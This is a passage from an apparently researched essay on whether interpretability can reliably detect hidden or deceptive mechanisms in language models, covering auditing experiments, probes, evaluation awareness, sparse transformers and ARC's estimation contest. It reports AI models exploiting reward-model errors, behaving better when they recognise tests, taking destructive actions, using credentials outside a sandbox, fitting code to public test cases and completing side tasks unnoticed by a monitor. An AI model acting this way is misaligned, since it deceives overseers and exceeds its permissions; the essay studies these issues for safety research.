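|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 80% | 2.2% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

A clean result can therefore mean a great deal or nothing, depending on a detection rate that nobody knows for real models.

A positive result is easier to use. If the audit also wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, it flags 80 models with the mechanism and 45 without it, so a flagged model has a 64% chance of having it. Researchers can then switch off the suspected mechanism and see whether the harmful behaviour stops, which they can't do with a mechanism they haven't found.

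The essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues that proving that a model contains no deception seems incredibly hard, and asks whether understanding 99%, or even 99.99%, of the model would be enough. One reader suggests running only the part of a model that people understand, so that if they understood 99.9% of it, anything hidden in the remaining 0.1% would have no effect. This would work in principle, but another commenter estimates that existing explanations account for only 20–50% of the small parts of models they address. A third worries that a part might carry more information than its label suggests, so running only the "understood" parts could still run something harmful.

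### A model with a hidden objective

One way to estimate a detection rate is to hide something in a model and see who finds it, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their experiment involved reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give high-scoring ones. Reward models make mistakes, and the researchers invented a list of them, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on documents describing these mistakes, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of giving whatever answers it predicted reward models would score highly.

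Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its replies, did not find it.

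Interpretability may not explain the difference, because the successful teams also had the training data, which included documents describing the mistakes the model had learned to exploit. With only four teams, the experiment can't separate the two advantages. When the researchers later compared techniques, searching text by its meaning was strongly competitive, even though it is much simpler than training a sparse autoencoder.

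Three successes out of three also don't establish a high detection rate. If each team had only a 50% chance, and their chances were independent, all three would still succeed one time in eight. The teams also studied a single model with a single objective, and they knew to look for something wrong. A model that picked up a harmful objective by accident would probably not have training documents that stated it explicitly. The experiment does show that auditors can sometimes uncover a hidden objective while most of the model remains unexplained.

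### Simple probes and sparse autoencoders

A partial explanation can also help people watch for one kind of problem while a model is in use. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in a model's activations by a weight, adds the results and raises a flag if the total exceeds a threshold. Researchers choose the weights by training the probe on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. The probe doesn't explain how the model arrived at those activations.

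In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well probes could detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They compared probes on raw activations with probes on the features of sparse autoencoders. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 of a different kind, including unseen attempts to get around the model's refusals. They also made harmless requests look harmful. One asked the model only to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

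The ordinary probe did better on unfamiliar requests than the probes that used features. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a probe that can use only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples. The ordinary probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests, where 1 means that every harmful request gets a higher score than every harmless one. Single features did much worse. Probes that combined about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar requests but noticeably worse on new ones. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap.

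This is partly because the autoencoder discards relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the reconstructed activations, its score on unfamiliar requests fell by 0.04 to 0.05. They also suggest that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, in which case even a perfect dictionary might lack a neat feature for it. They gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after this and similar results elsewhere.

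The features did help expose a fault in the data. In an early version of the experiment, a feature for question marks separated the two groups very well, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers noticed this and corrected the data, which probably helped the ordinary probe too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) also reports that readable features can expose faulty data but don't improve ordinary probing, and that simpler methods can find similar faults.

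A probe can therefore be useful although it explains very little, and it can work without identifying anything unique in the model. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples were enough to fit a working probe in each of 12 models. But collecting the activations in two ways gave two nearly perpendicular directions, and removing the first left the second almost intact. Both directions separate harmful from harmless requests, so neither can be the only representation of harmful intent.

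The lack of a guarantee matters when conditions change. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes trained on one model kept their accuracy on two of its successors, although further training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees. But on a separate set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one dataset also did not transfer to another. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an ordinary probe could not distinguish prompts that had got past a model's refusals from plainly harmful ones. This is a failure if the probe is meant to track whether the model will refuse, but not if it is meant to detect harm, since both kinds of prompt are harmful.

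Even a much better probe would raise mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a probe catches 99 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 10,100 requests, of which only about one in a hundred is harmful. A flag would therefore be a poor reason to ban the person who sent the request. Using the probe as a first filter would reduce the number of requests that need a slower, more careful check by 99%, but would miss one harmful request.

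### Tests that a model recognises

Internal evidence has also shown when a reassuring test result is misleading. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on how the company tested the model, describes what the company believes was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. The audit focused on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

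Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 on 100 invented scenarios in which it could do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. It did nothing wrong in any of them, but more than 80% of the time its output also included a remark that the scenario looked like a test. The model might behave just as well in real situations, or it might behave well only when a situation looks like a test.

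Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to compare the finished model with an earlier version from the same training run. Features for fake content and machine-generated text were among the ten whose activity had grown most on the test scenarios, while feature activity on ordinary documents had changed little. This suggested that the model's internal representation of being tested had strengthened during training, but not that this representation affected its behaviour.

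To find out, the researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to recognising a test. Ten were features from the autoencoder. They found the other four by comparing pairs of short texts. In each pair, one text described a test or a fictional situation. They then pushed the activations opposite to these directions at every token while the model worked through the scenarios.

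| Model and change | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unchanged | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, random features suppressed | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, test-related directions suppressed | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sonnet 4, unchanged | About 11% |

The random features are an important control because a strong enough push might make any model misbehave. Every test-related direction also made the model mention tests less often.

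More testing of the same kind would not have revealed this. If Sonnet 4.5 had an 8% chance of misbehaving in each unaltered scenario, it would get through all 100 without misbehaving only about once in 4,200 attempts, so luck does not explain the clean result.

Still, 8–9% is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. Anthropic acknowledges that the changes may have impaired the model's reasoning, or that some of the directions may have combined awareness of tests with a tendency to behave well. The effect also varied between sets of scenarios. Harmful actions rose from zero to one or a few cases out of 50 in a set about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in a set about financial crime. Without any intervention, the activity of the main features predicted only a small part of the variation in the model's behaviour. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests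 explained some but not all of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models.

The comparison of features also turned up none related to deception or secrecy, though its detection rate, in the sense used in the earlier example, was unknown. Anthropic found the result mildly reassuring but added that an absence of evidence could not rule out strategic deception.

### How far Anthropic relies on internal evidence

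Outside testers had a similar concern about Sonnet 4.5. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were partly due to its awareness of being tested. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic decided not to publish full results from three families of extreme scenarios. It said, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that it does not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real situation of that kind.

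Later models have made the problem harder to avoid. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions when Anthropic suppressed its awareness of being tested, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggested that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than it appears in tests, or that suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious in real use. Anthropic later found that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations, although the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

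Internal evidence can also help to interpret bad behaviour that testers have already seen. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive, which the actions alone would not have shown. If a model does not know that it is breaking a rule, developers could make the rule clearer, but that may not help if the model already knows.

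Anthropic based its favourable safety verdict for Sonnet 4.5 on "the preponderance of the evidence", most of which came from watching how the model behaved rather than from interpretability. The company also wrote that even a perfect understanding of the model's behaviour in artificial tests would probably not be enough, because people would still need to see how it behaves in realistic, high-stakes situations.

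Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims. One is that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread and undetected misalignment (harmful aims or tendencies that their developers did not intend). Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. It argues separately that safeguards would probably limit the harm even if some of the models were misaligned. One limitation it lists is that the models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

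In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. So the change came from what models had done, not from a mechanism researchers had found inside them. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at "low".

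The same difficulty affects signs of improvement. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. That suspicion may account for some of the drop, though probably not all of it, since Opus 5.5 expressed suspicion less often and its rate was nearly as low, at 3.3%.

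### Do several partial checks add up?

Anthropic says it deals with this uncertainty about Mythos 5.2 by drawing on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* defends this general approach. It argues that neither internal nor behavioural methods are likely to be highly reliable for systems far more intelligent than people. It also argues that a method with many faults is still valuable if it makes different mistakes from the others.

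The case for combining checks is strong if they fail independently. In the example at the start, one model in ten has a harmful mechanism, and each check finds it 80% of the time. The second column below shows how quickly the probability of a harmful mechanism would fall after several clean results if the checks were independent. The third column shows the same calculation if one in ten of the models with a harmful mechanism has a type that none of the checks can detect.

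| Number of clean checks | Chance of a mechanism if checks fail independently | Chance if 10% of mechanisms escape every check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 0.44% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0.004% | 1.1% |

After five checks, the remaining risk is about 1 in 28,000 if the checks are independent, but about 1 in 90 if they share the blind spot. With the shared blind spot, no number of further checks of the same kind would reduce the risk much.

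Different evaluations of a model probably share blind spots. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that many of the evaluators in that card were models from the same family as the one they were judging, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Evaluations can also fail together when a model recognises an artificial scenario, because it may then behave well for both Anthropic and outside testers. Interpretability can help, as it did with Sonnet 4.5, but not if researchers examine activations only on prompts the model recognises as tests, because the mechanism that matters may not be active on those prompts.

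Different methods do not necessarily contribute different information. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that combining probes on features with other kinds of probe did not consistently beat combinations that left the features out. Checks can also contradict each other. According to the *Claude Opus 4.8 system card*, one measure showed that this model mentioned tests more often than recent models, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong. It may have had good reasons, but when checks conflict, their reliability depends on the judgement of the people who decide which one to believe.

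Some checks have fewer weaknesses in common. In one experiment, Anthropic told Sonnet 4.5 to complete a harmful side task without alerting another model that was monitoring it. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 1.5% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning and 43% of the time when the reasoning was hidden. Any check that depends on reading a model's reasoning could likewise become much weaker if future models reason in a form that people can't read. A sandbox that gives the model no access to important systems doesn't depend on reading its reasoning or trusting it to behave well, although the sandbox may have its own faults.

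Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using mechanistic interpretability for safety. An audit of a model's internals that found no problems could make people less safe if they removed a sandbox or stopped monitoring the model because of it. The same kind of audit could do little harm if people used it only to find extra reasons for suspicion, apart from false alarms and the resources it takes.

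Researchers could partly measure how often their checks miss the same mechanisms by planting mechanisms in many models, as Marks and colleagues did in one. If two checks each missed 20 out of 100 planted mechanisms and their failures were independent, we would expect them to have about 4 misses in common. If they both missed the same 20, the second check would have added nothing. Even then, the result would apply only to mechanisms people had thought to plant, and those that arise by accident in training may be harder to find.

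## Could complete explanation become practical?

Some obstacles to completely explaining a large model could shrink. Engineers could train networks with simpler inner workings, AI systems could do work that now takes researchers days, and an optimisation process like the one that trains a network could search for an explanation of how the network works.

### Training networks with few connections

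In an ordinary transformer, almost every neuron connects to every entry in the residual stream, so the model can spread one concept over many neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models with far fewer connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and kept fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

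The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the matching quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 when they held everything else in the model at its average value. A model reaches that loss if it gives the right answer a probability of about 86% every time. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary for the task.

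The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections and is short enough to describe in full. One neuron is active on both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and uses two if the average is high enough. This method should fail in some cases. As a made-up example, suppose the threshold is 0.15.

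| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One (right) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |
| Short flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both mistakes from the circuit, and the full sparse model made them. Ordinary models of similar ability also made the mistake on long lists. These correct predictions are better evidence for the explanation than a high score on the original task, because the researchers had not chosen the circuit to reproduce these errors.

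However, the explanations are complete only for their narrow tasks. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 connections, and components that the researchers left out of their simplified account have another 1,217. A complete explanation of the model would have to cover what all these connections do on other text. The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day to interpret.

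### Can pruning invent a circuit?

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on models trained on children's stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker and less consistent advantage on the third. But Drori found that pruning, the search for a small circuit, can produce one that the model doesn't use.

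In one test, Drori pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to learn this. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes. Choosing which parts to remove is a kind of training, and it can create a new mechanism from the parts that remain.

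A second test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori pruned with name pairs of opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by using the gender of the first name or by reversing the gender of the second. The full model gave the right word an average probability of 81% even when both names had the same gender, so it wasn't just reversing the second name's gender. Yet many of the 77 pruning runs that met the target produced circuits that gave the right word almost no probability when the genders matched.

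Drori concludes that the pruning method is at fault and that the results are weak evidence about sparse training. The results also don't apply directly to every circuit at OpenAI. Drori replaced the removed parts with zero because this gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues used average values, which Drori suspects would have been more faithful. But Drori estimates that with average values, the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" would have needed about 100 nodes. Successful predictions independently support the bracket circuit. Without such support, a small size and a readable diagram don't show that a circuit is faithful.

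### The cost, and ordinary models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models of this kind could become much more efficient, but are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones. They also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. This method therefore probably won't produce an explainable frontier model. Gao and colleagues still hope to build explainable models as capable as GPT-3, which was released in 2020, and to look for the same patterns in larger models.

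They also tried to explain an ordinary model using a sparse one, training the two together with "bridges" that translate each layer's activations in one model into activations in the other. They changed a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in a four-layer ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. These results suggest that the two models represent some things in corresponding ways, but two edits explain very little of how the ordinary model works.

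Ordinary models may also be easier to simplify than they seem. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that further training can make a transformer's attention orders of magnitude sparser and much simpler to trace with cross-layer transcoders. This could help with a large omission from Anthropic's attribution graphs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* finds that descriptions based on ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse as those based on sparse autoencoder features, so researchers may not always need to train a separate dictionary. In both cases, researchers would still need to work out what the remaining parts do.

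### Letting a language model write the explanations

Even a sparse model has tens of thousands of nonzero weights, too many for people to study one by one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) used a language model to study them instead in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where in a large body of text the network's predictions changed most. For each weight, the language model then wrote up to 100 short programs describing where the weight matters, and an automatic test picked the best.

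The test restores the weight only in the places that the program picks out. Suppose the network's loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight in those places lowers the loss to 2.002, the description recovers 80% of the weight's effect. Restoring it only in the other places should recover little, for example 20% if the loss falls to 2.008. To pass, a description must recover at least 75% in the places it picks out, and the other places must recover at most 25%. It must also apply to no more than half the text, because a description that picked out every place would otherwise get a perfect score.

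For one weight in the OpenAI model, the description "the current word is 'import' or 'from'" passed, recovering all of the weight's effect. A language model proposed the description, but the network's own loss determined whether it passed. The researchers then tested the winning descriptions on new text.

| Network | Nonzero weights that pass on the original text | Nonzero weights that pass reliably on new text |
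|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Nearly all the explanations that appeared to work on Pythia failed on new text. An automatic system that generates many explanations will produce some that fit by chance, so independent tests are essential. The pass rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, although the ranking of the four networks stayed the same.

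Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that zero weights need no explanation, so the great majority of a sparse model's weights are interpretable. This is true but makes the result sound stronger than it is, because the network computes only with its nonzero weights. If a network has 100,000 weights and 99% are zero, about 150 of the 1,000 nonzero weights would have a reliable description. The descriptions also identify when a weight matters without explaining what it computes, as the researchers acknowledge. They mostly refer to one or two nearby words, so they can't express a role that depends on the meaning of a passage.

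### Explanations that only a machine can follow

If AI systems eventually explain every weight in a large model, the explanation could be too long for anyone to read. It could still be complete as long as people know what it claims and can reliably check it. Mathematicians accepted a similar kind of proof for the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. The proof reduces the problem to over a thousand cases that a computer checks. People can understand why those cases are enough without going through each one.

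Whether such an explanation is useful depends on the question it's meant to answer. AIcrowd's *problem setup*, the documentation for a contest run by that company and ARC, distinguishes mechanistic estimation from mechanistic interpretability, which it describes as understanding what neurons represent. A company could use a long calculation that only a computer can follow to find out how often its model will fail, but an engineer couldn't use it to learn what the model had represented incorrectly unless another program could pick out the few steps that mattered.

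Checking is also harder when the AI system that wrote the explanation may not be trustworthy. Tests on new text can show that an explanation usually works, but a dishonest system could misdescribe a rare and dangerous case and still pass. A compact proof would avoid this problem, but none yet covers a whole language model. Until one does, people would have to rely on tests, preferably ones the system had not seen.

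### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, ARC and AIcrowd opened a contest that judges machine-written methods by their results. Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates its average outputs within a fixed compute limit. ARC wants such methods because a highly intelligent system might recognise a staged opportunity to misbehave, so testing it on many inputs may not reveal what it would do in an unusual situation. AIcrowd calls random networks the base case and trained networks the ultimate goal.

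The first phase used deep networks, on which ARC's own methods break down. In June, AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, four times as deep as those in the warm-up round, and more than $150,000 in total prizes for the whole contest.

A good score may not mean a better explanation. One successful entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), reports a score 4.2 times better than the reference sampling method. The program uses the same set of carefully spaced inputs for every network, so its advantage over ordinary sampling comes partly from choosing better inputs, which reveals little about how any particular network works.

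Most of the best methods may also remain unknown. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026) cites an entrant who found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions scored better than their own, nearly all without a published description. Prizes for the best score give people a reason to keep their methods secret. ARC therefore offers separate prizes, of $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second, for the method that most improves understanding. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC is less interested in methods that depend heavily on sampling or on "opaque LLM-optimized code".

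The contest is also an early example of automated research. One entrant left almost all the work to language models and noticed a suspiciously sudden improvement. A second model, asked to check the first one's work, found that the first had fitted its program to the public test cases. The organisers can catch this by testing programs on new random networks, whose true averages they can calculate by sampling. An agent's explanation of why a frontier model refused a request would be harder to check, because there is no known right answer to compare it with.

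According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the second phase uses networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and closes on 17 October 2026. The ratio of layers to neurons per layer has fallen from 1/8 in the first phase to 1/64, so mechanistic methods should have a better chance if ARC's conjecture about depth is right. Even if these methods win, researchers would still need to explain trained networks.

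### Christiano's two bets

ARC ultimately wants to find explanations by optimisation, the way training finds networks. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in August 2026, describes its plan in *Returning to ARC* (2026) as depending mainly on two bets.

The first bet is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Suppose someone expects simulated billiard balls to spread evenly over a table, but they gather on one side. Christiano argues that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the system well enough to make a mechanistic estimate that roughly matches the result. He thinks neural networks differ from other computations only in being more complex, and that this bet is very likely to succeed.

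The historical record supports him less strongly than it may appear to, because mathematicians and physicists tend to choose problems they can make progress on. "Eventually" can also mean a very long time, and many theoretical computer scientists doubt ARC's similar conjecture about random circuits.

The second bet is that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. People found and explained mathematical patterns by hand, so if gradient descent (the usual training method) finds a neural network's behaviour, perhaps it can also find the explanation. Christiano calls this a much riskier bet and gives it less than a 50% chance.

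Whether complete explanation becomes practical depends a lot on how the computation it requires grows with the computation used in training. Suppose training a model takes 10²⁵ operations. If explaining the model takes ten times as many, it requires 10²⁶ operations, which is demanding but conceivable. If the requirement grows with the square of the training computation, it reaches 10⁵⁰ operations, which faster computers will not make practical.

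Explaining something can be much harder than finding it. Anyone with a computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in an instant, but no known method can recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The person who multiplied them already knows the primes. This is a reason to build an explanation during training, as ARC hopes to do, instead of from the finished network. It is not clear, though, that the steps of training contain the explanation as plainly as the multiplication contains the primes.

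Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Those goals include automatically finding explanations for models trained on real-world data, and using them to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. The 10% is his personal judgement, and he chose to lead the project. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months. He considers its approach significantly more likely to work than ambitious mechanistic interpretability.

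### Should researchers still aim for full understanding?

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that ambitious work, including the team's own, had produced disappointing results. Dictionaries still left large errors, and when researchers removed one component, others often took over. Modern models also produce long chains of reasoning and use tools, which makes their behaviour much harder to explain. The team saw no sign that training interpretable models would become cheap enough for frontier systems. The podcast host Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

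The team now prefers proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on today's models that stand in for a more important future goal. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and learned little about their usefulness from reducing their reconstruction error. It learned more by testing them on practical tasks. For example, the team says the best way to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it is being tested was a direction found by comparing a single pair of prompts, despite the enormous effort researchers had put into autoencoders.

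A few days after the sparse-transformer paper came out, its first author, Leo Gao, defended the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares full understanding to using a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect a running program directly instead of guessing from a few printed values. He also argues that a fix is more likely to keep working on future models if people know why it works.

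Gao argues that ambitious research can get good feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the ones their explanation predicts and see whether the model still performs well. On the strictest tests he knows of, every current method scores exactly zero, so researchers have to start with weaker tests and gradually make them harder. This answers the complaint that nobody can measure progress, but it doesn't show that progress on these tests will make models safer, which is what Nanda's team cares about.

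A reader of Gao's essay makes the more basic objection that AI models contain too much detail about the world for any person to hold in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty means ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The reader asks how settling for answers that are merely more reliable would differ from the pragmatic approach. Another reader replies that pragmatic methods are limited, because a model trained to avoid setting off a detector may learn to hide the problem, while a deeper understanding could let developers fix the cause. This is a good reason to want deeper understanding, but it isn't evidence that researchers can achieve it.

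The pragmatic approach can also undervalue research whose uses are hard to predict. A reader of the DeepMind post points out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how people would use their discoveries, and would have struggled to justify them by their benefits within ten years. Google DeepMind agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It recommends checking after about two weeks whether an exploratory project is making progress, and allows longer for work such as designing new architectures.

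The two sides disagree more about what additional researchers should work on than about what is possible. Google DeepMind doesn't rule out that ambitious methods could succeed with enough time, and wants people to judge them by their results on practical tasks. A method based on detailed understanding that clearly beat prompts and simple probes on an important task should therefore change its view, as should a large drop in the resources that interpretable models require.

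Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible, but he doesn't name a result that would persuade him to stop. His next goal is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, which he thinks would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2. Repeated failure to build the first would count against his plan. Drori suggests an easier test: change the pruning method so that it finds only faithful circuits, then check whether sparse models still have smaller ones. If the size difference disappeared, Gao would lose much of his best evidence that sparse training makes models easier to explain.
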